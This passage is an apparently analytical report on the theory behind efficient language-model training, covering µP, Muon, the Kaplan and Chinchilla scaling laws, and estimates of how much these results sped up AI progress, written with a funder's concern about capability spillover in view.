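The derivation of µP covers width, but developers also make networks deeper. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, and theorists have asked how much to shrink each contribution as the number of layers L grows. *Don't be lazy* (2025) compared dividing by √L with dividing by L, as its CompleteP scheme does. Settings transferred across depth only when contributions were divided by L, which also improved the deeper models. With √L, the layers stay close to the lazy regime, so extra depth helps less. At 1.9 billion parameters, CompleteP used between 11.8% and 34.4% less compute than µP, depending on the model's shape. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) extended transfer to batch size, length of training, and separate settings for different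 parts of the network.

Hyperparameter transfer was harder for mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Many of the largest open models work this way, because they can store more without doing more arithmetic per token. *μ-Parameterization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) still called extending µP to such models an open challenge. One difficulty, which Peng, Dibua and colleagues (2026) point out in *Complete-muE*, is that µP accounts only for changes of size within a fixed architecture, while adding experts changes the architecture and also leaves each expert with fewer tokens to learn from. Theorists have since derived rules of the same kind for the number and size of experts, in *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers*.

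The largest documented use of µP is a mixture-of-experts model from Kakao, a South Korean internet company. The model has 155 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Scale Step by Step*, first checked that µP worked on smaller models. They widened a 0.6-billion-parameter model by factors of two, four and eight, adding experts in proportion, up to 30.7 billion parameters. The best learning rate stayed the same across these sizes under µP, whereas it shifted at each size under standard rules.

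However, the best learning rate also falls as training gets longer, and µP has no rule for that. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a proxy a quarter as wide as the final model on about 500 billion tokens at several learning rates, measured how the best rate changed during training, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms. Extending the line twentyfold, to 10 trillion tokens, gave a learning rate of 0.000385. The final run had no sudden jumps in the loss. This shows that 0.000385 was good enough, but a different value might have been better, because the team couldn't afford to try others at full size.

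Kakao's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much compute µP saves a developer. The proxy runs took 6.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, and a search that also covered wider models would have added another 24 × 10²². Kim and colleagues put the final run at 98 times the proxy total, which makes the saving about 4% of the final run. But the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token puts the final run at only 16 times the proxy total, which makes the saving about 24%. Both percentages compare µP with a thorough search. A developer who guessed the learning rate would have saved the same compute but risked a worse model.

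### From the spectral condition to Muon

In 2023 Yang, James Simon (later the lead author of the learning mechanics paper) and Jeremy Bernstein restated µP as a single condition in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*. For a layer that takes n numbers and outputs m, the weight matrix and each update to it should both have a spectral norm of about √(m/n). The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The value √(m/n) comes from keeping the numbers about 1 in size. A list of n such numbers has a length of about √n, so the layer has to stretch its input by about √(m/n) to output m of them.

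For a square hidden layer, √(m/n) is 1 at every width. In the simplest case, an Adam update to such a layer is a matrix whose entries are all +η or −η, in a pattern that lines up with the input. Its spectral norm is ηn, so η must shrink as 1/n to keep the norm constant, which is the same hidden-layer rule as before. Kim and colleagues used this version of the theory to argue that µP would still work when experts are added, because each expert's matrices change shape only when the width changes.

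The condition also suggests a different optimizer. If the spectral norm is the right way to measure the size of an update, one can ask which update of a given size lowers the loss fastest. Any gradient matrix G can be written as

G = UΣVᵀ,

where U and V contain pairs of output and input directions, and Σ contains a strength for each pair. The fastest update with a spectral norm of 1 is −UVᵀ, which keeps all the directions and sets every strength to 1. Suppose the strengths are 10, 1 and 0.1. An ordinary gradient step scaled to the same spectral norm moves the weights by 1, 0.1 and 0.01 in the three directions, so it almost ignores the last two. The new step moves them by 1 in all three.

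Muon, which Keller Jordan, Bernstein and others published in 2024, is an optimizer built around this step. It keeps a running average of recent gradients for each hidden weight matrix and makes the strengths in that average roughly equal. An exact decomposition at every training step would be too slow, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, which AI chips do quickly. Engineers usually train the rest of the network with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each training step. *ExpertMuon-Compass* (2026), for example, uses AdamW for the embeddings, the output layer, the biases and the normalization settings.

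Moonshot AI used a version of Muon in 2025 to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, and Zhipu AI used Muon for GLM-4.5. Many versions of Muon multiply the step by a factor that depends on the size of the matrix, so the right learning-rate rule varies between them. Kakao's model, which used Muon together with µP, kept the 1/n rule for most of its hidden matrices, and the learning rate still transferred.

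Estimates of Muon's speed-up over AdamW vary a lot. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025), Moonshot reported that Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about 52% of the compute. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford carefully tuned every optimizer, including AdamW, and measured a smaller speed-up for matrix-based optimizers such as Muon. It was about 1.4 times at 100 million parameters and 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. They attributed many of the larger claims to poorly tuned baselines. If the decline continued, the gain on a frontier model would be very small. Moonshot's decision to train a trillion-parameter model with Muon suggests that its engineers expected a larger gain, but a company's choice of optimizer is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

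Theory also has to share the credit for Muon. Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018 with a different motivation, multiplies the gradient on each side by a matrix built from past gradients. With only the current gradient, its step is

(GGᵀ)^(−1/4) G (GᵀG)^(−1/4) = UVᵀ,

which is Muon's step. So engineers had come close to Muon before anyone stated the spectral condition. The theory supplied a simpler reason for the step and linked it to the scaling rules, and the fast approximation made it practical.

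### How much credit theory deserves

The most direct test of µP itself is Kalra and Barkeshli's *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026). Under AdamW, a standard transformer and a µP transformer differ in four ways: the learning rate of the embedding layer, the initial size of the output weights, the learning rate of the normalization layers, and the scaling of attention. Kalra and Barkeshli tested all 16 combinations of these choices on models with widths from 128 to 2,048. They judged each combination by how well a simple formula predicted the loss, whether mistakes in the learning rate mattered less as the model grew, and how low the loss would eventually go.

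Nearly all of µP's benefit came from its learning rate for the embedding layer. A standard model given that rate matched µP on all three measures, while a µP model given the standard rate became unstable. Kalra and Barkeshli also switched the rate partway through training. Lowering it in a µP model left a loss gap of 0.1 to 0.2 at the end of training, and earlier switches did more damage. Raising it early in a standard model's training removed the instability. The initial size of the output weights hardly mattered.

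This counts less against the theory than it may seem to, because Kalra and Barkeshli's "standard" model already lowers its learning rate as 1/n in every layer. That is the central rule of µP, and the mistake is applying it to the embedding layer as well, where there is no sum over the width. Yang and colleagues had warned in 2022 that lowering the learning rate of the whole network would leave the word embeddings of a wide model almost untrained.

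Other parts of the theory did worse. Yang and colleagues argued that µP should be the only scaling scheme that allows transfer across width, but the standard scheme with a corrected embedding layer transfers just as well. Kalra and Barkeshli were surprised to find that a layer that learns too slowly makes training unstable, which the theory had not predicted. The u-µP paper also reports a problem with µP's embedding learning rate, and better results after changing it.

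Kalra and Barkeshli used one text dataset, one random seed per setting and models of up to about a billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest models or for Muon. They did find the same pattern in an image classifier, where only the input layer's learning rate made much difference. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) adds some support. It measured how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move, which matters because larger steps are safe when the gradient changes slowly. One of the fitted constants was 20 to 30 times smaller for the embedding layer than for other groups of weights.

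A grant from the Simons collaboration on the physics of learning supported Kalra and Barkeshli's work, so general science funding paid for a result that any developer can use to train models more reliably. Barkeshli also works at Meta's superintelligence lab.

Developers can also skip µP and fit a rule to their own measurements. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did this for its first large language models in 2024. It trained many small models, found the best learning rate for each amount of compute, and fitted a curve in which the learning rate is proportional to compute to the power −0.125. On this curve, a thousandfold increase in compute lowers the learning rate by a factor of about 2.4. The method needs no theory of feature learning, and it accounts for longer training as well as larger models. But according to Kalra and Barkeshli, the search takes a lot of compute, and the curve may fail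 outside the measured range. Kakao's engineers combined the two approaches, using µP for width and a fitted line for the number of tokens.

The mathematics behind µP is also further from real training than its success suggests. The derivation takes the width to infinity while the number of training steps stays fixed. In practice, the number of steps far exceeds the width. Kalra and Barkeshli trained for 10,000 steps at widths of 2,048 or less, and longer runs take hundreds of thousands of steps. The derivation also holds the dataset fixed, though developers normally give larger models more data. Finally, it assumes that updates line up fully with the signals they act on. Katie Everett and colleagues measured this alignment in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* and concluded that existing theory may be too conservative. In many of their experiments, the theory would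 have excluded the learning-rate rules that performed best.

Transfer is useful only if the best learning rate settles at a small width while the loss keeps improving with more width. If both settled at the same width, a developer would have no reason to train the large model. The infinite-width limit explains why the best learning rate should settle eventually, but not why it has nearly settled at a width of 256, when the network is still far from its limit. *Tensor Programs V* raises this puzzle but does not solve it, and even a perfect theory of the limit would leave it open. Soufiane Hayou has since proved, in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under µP* (2026), that the best rate converges under µP, but only for networks with no nonlinear steps.

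Without the theory, engineers would probably still have found a workable rule for the hidden layers. The theory's most distinctive contribution was to show that different layers need different rules. By 2020, engineers had already worked out part of the answer by trial and error. OpenAI trained the smallest GPT-3 model, with a width of 768, at a learning rate of 0.0006, and the largest, with a width of 12,288, at 0.00006. The width grew 16 times and the learning rate fell 10 times, not far from the 16-fold drop that the 1/n rule would give. But OpenAI lowered the rate for the whole network, including the embedding layer. Kalra and Barkeshli suspect that embedding layers that learn too slowly have been an overlooked cause of unstable training ever since.

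## Compute-optimal scaling rules and how much they owe to theory

Before engineers can set a learning rate, they have to decide how large the model will be and how much text to train it on. A larger model needs more compute for each token, so with a fixed compute budget, engineers can add parameters only by training on fewer tokens. Scaling laws let them calculate how to make this tradeoff, and have shaped the design of most large language models since GPT-3. But researchers found these laws by measurement, so it isn't obvious that theory is responsible for their effects, good or bad.

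### The formula and the best split

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to the losses of more than 400 models at DeepMind:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the final loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants fit to the data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because the next word can't always be predicted. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from having finite data.

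Training compute also depends on N and D. For each token, the network uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, or 2N operations in all. Working out the gradient takes about twice as many again, so the total is

C ≈ 6ND.

To find the best split of a fixed C, replace D with C/(6N):

L = E + A/N^a + B(6N/C)^b

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero, which after some tidying gives

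aA/N^a = bB/D^b.

At this point a model 1% larger, trained on 1% less text, would gain on one term what it lost on the other. Solving for N gives

N = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b)) × (C/6)^(b/(a+b)).

So the best number of parameters grows as C to the power b/(a+b), and the best number of tokens as C to the power a/(a+b). If a and b are equal, both grow as the square root of compute, so the number of tokens per parameter stays constant. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two grow at nearly the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter.

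At 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N and C = 120N². For a budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations,

N = √(5.76 × 10²³ / 120) ≈ 6.9 × 10¹⁰,

or about 69 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind had spent that budget on Gopher, a model four times as large.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

When DeepMind built Gopher, most developers followed an earlier rule. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, excluding embeddings, on up to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell as a power of model size, data and compute. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The model's shape had little effect, and changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few per cent.

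"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of training data as C^0.27, where C is compute. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text. The paper said that "big models may be more important than big data," and developers acted on it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, but each trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

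Hoffmann and colleagues tested larger models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split in three ways. First, they trained each size for four different lengths and found the lowest loss at every level of compute. Second, they varied the model size within each of nine fixed compute budgets, which gave a U-shaped loss curve with the best size at the bottom. Third, they fitted the formula above. The three methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so with ten times the compute, the model and the dataset should each be about three times larger.

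The formula fit was wrong because the fitting program had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points by reading their positions and colours off a published chart. They noticed that the original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the other two methods, and that the stated margin of error was so narrow that it would have taken some 600,000 training runs to justify. The corrected constants (E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085, b = 0.366) imply about 20 tokens per parameter.

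To test the rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher. The corrected formula shows where the improvement should come from:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Predicted penalty for finite size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Predicted penalty for finite data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Total above E | 0.182 | 0.157 |
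| Score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Chinchilla also needed much less compute to run. The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because DeepMind also changed the optimizer from Adam to AdamW, stored a more precise copy of the weights and altered the mix of data. DeepMind had only these two runs at that scale. But a smaller test supports the result. With 10²¹ operations, a 2.8-billion-parameter model sized by the new rule beat a 4.7-billion-parameter model sized by Kaplan's. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the change of rule improved efficiency 3.7-fold.

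### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule was the cause. Kaplan's team had lowered the learning rate over the same long period in every run, so shorter runs ended before it had come down. Two later studies found other causes.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) pointed to Kaplan and colleagues' choice to leave the embedding table out of their parameter counts. The table grows only in proportion to the model's width, while the rest of the model grows much faster, so the table makes up about 1% of a model with 10 billion other parameters but half of a model with 10 million. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training curves for models of the sizes Kaplan's team had used, and left the embeddings out of the count. The fitted exponent was between 0.74 and 0.78, close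 to Kaplan's 0.73. They then trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, worked in the other direction. They reproduced Kaplan's procedure and repaired it step by step, using more than 900 training runs in all. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size changed as follows:

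| Change to Kaplan's procedure | Exponent |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the output layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with no decay | 0.50 |

The warm-up is an opening phase in which the learning rate climbs from zero. Kaplan's lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the smallest models should have trained in total. Those models had to train past the warm-up, so they seemed to need more data than they did. The table is also evidence against Hoffmann's explanation, since the exponent reached 0.50 with a constant learning rate.

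The two studies disagree about how much the counting matters, partly because one explains Kaplan's raw fit of 0.88 and the other explains the value of 0.73 after an adjustment for batch size. But both attribute the error to bookkeeping and tuning on small models. Finding it did not require a theory of learning, although µP addresses one of the causes, the need to retune the learning rate as models grow.

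### Why developers now train for longer

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a company also pays every time someone uses the model. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a smaller model costs less to run. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives this as the reason developers train small models on more than 20 tokens per parameter. It finds a further advantage for small models when users have a model attempt each problem many times, because a small model can make more attempts for the same money.

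Under the corrected formula, a 35-billion-parameter model would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens, or 104 per parameter, to match Chinchilla's loss. Training it would take 30% more compute than training Chinchilla did, but generating each token would take half as much. After about 2.5 trillion generated tokens, the smaller model would have used less compute in total.

Developers have gone much further than that. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, checked 257 published models. The median was 1,040 tokens per parameter for ordinary models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion. Chinchilla's ratio is therefore no longer widely followed, but developers still use the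 formula behind it and add the compute needed to run the model.

The formula is changing too. Good text is scarce, so developers often train on the best of it several times, and each repetition is worth less than the one before. Huang and colleagues fitted a law that allows for this, on models of 60 to 271 million parameters, and it predicted the losses of a 778-million-parameter model to within 0.3%. They also found that simply adding the two penalties, as Hoffmann's formula does, gave an error about three times larger than a version in which the bigger penalty dominates:

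L = E + [(A/N^a)^q + (B/D^b)^q]^(1/q), with q ≈ 3.7.

The derivation of the best split still works after this change because q cancels out of the exponents. With Huang's values for a and b and no repeated text, the best model size grows as C^0.53, so model size and data should still grow at nearly the same rate.

### Measured first, explained later

Simon and colleagues list scaling laws among theory's practical successes, but they also compare them to the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm, which people found by measurement long before anyone could derive them.

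Physicists played a large part in the measurements. Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who co-led the 2020 study, both trained in physics. They compared their results to the ideal gas law and hoped someone would find the "statistical mechanics" underlying them. They chose a few bulk quantities, varied them over many orders of magnitude, looked for simple laws, and checked the laws against each other.

Kaplan's law for compute had the loss falling as C^−0.050. But under Kaplan's rule for splitting compute between model size and data, the data grew so slowly that, by the separate law for data, the loss could fall only as about C^−0.03. The two laws could not both hold indefinitely, and the team calculated that they would conflict at around a trillion parameters. They guessed that a model of that size might have learned everything it could from its text. If data grows as C^0.5 instead, the law for data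 gives an exponent of 0.095 × 0.5 ≈ 0.048, and the conflict nearly vanishes. In hindsight, the conflict looks like a symptom of the wrong split, which nobody corrected for another two years.

Still, measuring a power law does not require training in physics. Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, a Chinese internet company, had published similar curves in 2017, and a team at a machine-learning laboratory made the 2022 correction.

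Older learning theory contributed the form of Hoffmann's formula, which splits a trained model's error into an irreducible part, a part due to limited model size, and a part due to limited training. The same theory suggested exponents of about ½ for the last two, at least for simple networks, whereas the first fit gave 0.34 and 0.28. The theoretical values would still have led to the correct advice to grow model and data equally, because the best growth rates depend only on the ratio of the exponents. Nobody seems to have drawn that conclusion in 2020, and it would have been a lucky guess, because the theory did not cover transformers. The figure of 20 tokens per parameter would still have needed measurement.

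### What sets the exponents

Theorists have several explanations for why the loss follows a power law at all.

One explanation of power-law scaling starts from the geometry of the data. Suppose a model divides the space of possible inputs into N small regions and treats all inputs in a region alike. In d dimensions, halving the width of every region takes 2^d times as many regions, so the error falls as a power of N, with an exponent proportional to 1/d. Real data have far fewer effective dimensions than the number of pixels or words suggests, which would explain why the exponents are not close to zero.

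The quantization model gives another answer, in which a model learns skills one by one, starting with the most common. If the k-th most common skill is needed with frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+s), a model that has learned the first n skills still fails on the rest. Their frequencies add up to roughly 1/n^s, so the loss falls as a power law in n with exponent s.

Other explanations of scaling laws start from the network's internal structure. A model stores more features than its layers have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. For two random directions in n dimensions, the squared overlap is 1/n on average, so the interference shrinks as a power of the width even if the data contain no power law. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, also give evidence that the data don't fully explain scaling laws. They trained models on sequences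 of tunable complexity, such as random walks on graphs, and found power-law scaling where the data had no power-law structure.

Each of these mechanisms can produce a power law, so observing that real losses follow one does little to decide between them. Predicting the exponent would be a much better test. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues, including Eric Michaud and Blake Bordelon, who have both worked on such explanations, concluded that no framework can robustly predict the exponents in advance across realistic settings. Estimates of the exponents also differ between studies. Huang's value for a is 0.112 and Besiroglu's is 0.348, partly because the two teams chose different formulas and got very different values of E.

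Simon and colleagues do point to one paper as progress. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict how the loss falls with more data when model size and compute are not the constraint. Their argument has three steps:

- The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^−β. A sample of P tokens has random noise of about 1/√P, which drowns out any weaker link. A model can therefore make use of context only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)).
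- The next token becomes easier to predict as the context gets longer, and the remaining uncertainty falls towards its limit as n^−γ.
- Putting the first distance into the second law, the loss above its floor falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple AI-written stories, they measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. With 100 times more text, a model could use context about 14 times longer, and its excess loss would fall by 57%. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Both predictions agreed well with the losses of transformers they trained.

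This is the best result of its kind so far, but it is not quite a prediction from the text alone. The team estimated γ from the losses of trained models, because counting long sequences of words directly would take far too much data. Several different architectures gave the same value, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The tests covered contexts of a few tens of tokens, while current models use more than 100,000, and the margin of error for Wikipedia is wide (±0.025). The theory also has no exponent for model size, so it can't be used to work out how to split a compute budget between model size and data.

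### What the credit means for a funder

If the credit belongs to the physicist's method of measuring bulk quantities and looking for laws, then this kind of research has a strong practical record, and a funder who wants useful results should pay for careful experiments by people with that training. But the funder also has to accept the capability spillover. Companies learned from the method's best-known result how to get a better model for the same money, and they could use the law without explaining it.

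If theorists are judged only on their derivations, they deserve very little credit or blame for scaling laws, because a derivation that comes years after the measurement adds almost nothing to what developers know. It would be inconsistent to cite scaling laws as evidence that theory works and then call them mere measurement when someone raises their spillover into AI capabilities.

Future derivations could matter more than past ones, because someone who knows what sets an exponent may learn how to improve it. Halving the excess loss takes 42 times as much data at an exponent of 0.185, but would take only 16 times as much at 0.25. Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to look for methods with better exponents. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that undiscovered architectures may have them, and mention that convolutional networks already beat the limit that applies to transformers on some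 artificial data with a hierarchical structure. Explaining the exponents therefore carries more risk of spillover than one would expect from its lack of present use. The Simons collaboration helped to pay for Cagnetta's work, so it did not depend on safety money.

### Forecasting a model before training it

Scaling laws also have a safety use. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report describes how the company predicted the model's final loss soon after the run began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The company fitted the losses of these smaller models with a power of compute plus a constant. Hoffmann's formula takes the same form when compute is split optimally between model size and data. The loss above E then falls as C^(−ab/(a+b)), or about C^−0.18, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the excess loss.

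OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. It gave safety as a reason for this work, saying that knowing a model's capabilities before training it can improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment. OpenAI said it planned to register such predictions before future runs. With a reliable forecast, a developer could prepare tests and security measures while the model was still in training, or decide not to train it. The same forecast shows a company whether an expensive run will pay off, so developers would want it even without an interest in safety.

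Safety decisions depend on particular abilities, which loss predicts poorly. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that a smooth fall in loss could hide sudden changes in what a model can do. Suppose a task has 50 steps that must all go right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task in 0.5% of attempts. At 99% per step, it will finish in 61%. A gradual improvement in each step looks like a sudden new ability, and a developer who had tested only the weaker model would have seen almost no successes.

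Lower loss does not improve every ability, either. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but did worse on four, including formal logic and a set of questions about moral scenarios. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, ranking by loss and ranking by an average over 37 groups of tests gave the same winner in only 59 of 71 comparisons, though many of the comparisons were close. OpenAI reported a task on which larger models had done worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

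Harmful behaviour can be even less closely tied to loss. DeepMind generated 25,000 passages with Chinchilla and scored them for toxic language with an automatic classifier. The average score was 0.087, compared with 0.081 for Gopher, so a considerably better model was about as toxic. Truthfulness improved unexpectedly. Earlier researchers had found that larger models were more likely to repeat common misconceptions, but on the same test Chinchilla scored 43.6% and Gopher 29.5%. A forecast based on loss alone would not have predicted either result.

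A developer can instead fit a curve to the dangerous behaviour itself, without a theory of how the model learned. Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 for behaviour too rare to show up in ordinary testing, such as helping with dangerous chemistry. They estimated how likely each of a limited number of queries was to produce a harmful answer, and found that the highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they added queries. They could then forecast the highest probability for up to a thousand times as many queries. This deals with failures that don't show up in an average loss, but it forecasts how a finished model will behave in wider use, not how a larger model will behave.

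## Estimating how much these results sped up AI

A funder who worries about capability spillover wants to know how much sooner powerful AI systems will arrive because of a given result. Nobody can observe this directly, but a funder can estimate it by working out how much compute the result saves, converting that saving into time, and then allowing for other people finding the same result. The estimate gets less certain with each step.

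### Measuring the saving

The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old method needs 10²² operations to reach some loss and a new one needs 5 × 10²¹, the gain is 2. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function of compute, f(C), because some improvements help large models much more than small ones. The new method then needs C/f(C) operations to match the old method trained with C operations.

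They first ran ablations, removing one improvement at a time from a small Transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over an LSTM, the older kind of language network that reads text one token at a time. The measured advantage with all the improvements combined was only 7.9-fold. Multiplying the speed-ups claimed in separate papers is therefore likely to give too large a total.

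Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers and LSTMs of different sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters. The loss above its floor fell as C^−0.093 for Transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. Undoing the main changes to Transformers since 2017 hardly altered the slope. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM:

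| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's split of compute to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |

The shares are calculated on a log scale because the gains multiply. The Transformer did not come from physics-style theory, so the Chinchilla rule is the only large item here that could be credited to the field, and only if measuring a law counts as theory.

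These totals depend on extending the LSTM curve across about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way, keeping the measured losses at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The factor of 3.7 doesn't change because it comes from a separate calculation, so the Chinchilla rule's share would be 21% of the lowest total and 12% of the highest.

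### Other estimates of algorithmic progress

An older approach uses data from models that people have already trained. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) took 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law with an added term for the year. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Over nine years that is about a 22,000-fold reduction in compute, though no two models in their data showed a gain that large.

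The two studies disagree sharply about the Transformer, which Ho and colleagues estimated gave only a 7.2-fold gain (3.3 to 45.7). They assumed that it lowers the loss by the same percentage at every size, which rules out the steeper slope that Gundlach and colleagues measured. Ho and colleagues' method also can't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the gains from better data and better model recipes. They trained combinations of published recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored the models on ten fairly easy test sets. Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain (the match with the Chinchilla rule's figure is a coincidence). The newest recipe and data together improved on the oldest pair by a factor of 1.57 a year,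 much less than the 2.8 implied by an 8-month halving time. Patel and Han suggest that their models were too small to show many of the gains.

Ho has since reviewed the evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Ho's best guess for the rate of progress is now 10 times a year including post-training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Ho also accepts a damaging criticism of the 2024 study, which is that it assumed all developers had equally good methods at any one time. Without that assumption, progress could be up to nine times slower. Some published estimates give similar halving times of 6 to 8 months, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this agreement is misleading because the estimates measure different things. One of them, for example, concerns the cost of running models.

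None of these studies gives a figure for the gain from hyperparameter transfer. Gundlach's team and Patel and Han tuned the learning rate for both the old and new models they compared, so their results exclude any benefit from finding good settings with less compute. Patel and Han also chose the best split between model size and data for each recipe, so their results exclude the Chinchilla gain too.

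### How much the Chinchilla rule saved

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the factor of 3.7 by assuming Hoffmann's formula is correct and working out what a developer would lose by following Kaplan's rule. By their formula, the gain rises from about 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations to 3.4 at 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴. Ho and colleagues had earlier compared the best losses predicted by the two laws and got smaller figures, from 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 to 4 at the scale of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

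Two corrections lower the larger figures. One replaces the original constants in Hoffmann's formula, which Gundlach and colleagues used, with Besiroglu's corrected ones. This makes the gain at 1.3 × 10²² operations about 2.4.

The other correction accounts for what developers actually did. Gundlach and colleagues warn that they don't know which recipe many models followed, so their calculation can't show what caused historical progress. For Gopher's compute budget, their version of Kaplan's rule calls for about 720 billion parameters and 115 billion tokens, and their formula gives a 13-fold gain from switching to Chinchilla's split. The real Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, which is closer to Chinchilla's split. Starting from that model, the gain is about 4-fold with the original constants and about 2-fold with the corrected ones.

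Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-3 and PaLM trained on only 1.7 and 1.44 tokens per parameter, so developers were certainly using far too little text, even though they weren't following Kaplan's rule exactly. A gain of 2 to 4 is a fair estimate for the large models of 2020 to 2022, and the figure of 3.7 is near the top of that range.

### From a saving to months

Without the result, a developer could reach the same performance by waiting until it had more compute. If compute grows by a factor g each year, it grows by gᵗ in t years. Setting gᵗ equal to the gain gives

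t = ln(gain) / ln(g).

Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1 times a year, the trend for notable models. At that rate, a 3.7-fold gain equals about 11 months of growth (ln 3.7 / ln 4.1 = 1.31/1.41 = 0.93 years).

For hyperparameter transfer, this estimate uses an illustrative gain of 1.2. That is towards the upper end of the range from Kakao's figures, which implied that µP saved between 4% and 24% of the cost of the final run. Removing a one-in-six chance that a training run fails and has to restart from scratch would give the same gain. At a growth rate of 4.1 times a year, a gain of 1.2 is worth about 7 weeks, and a gain of 1.04 would be worth 10 days.

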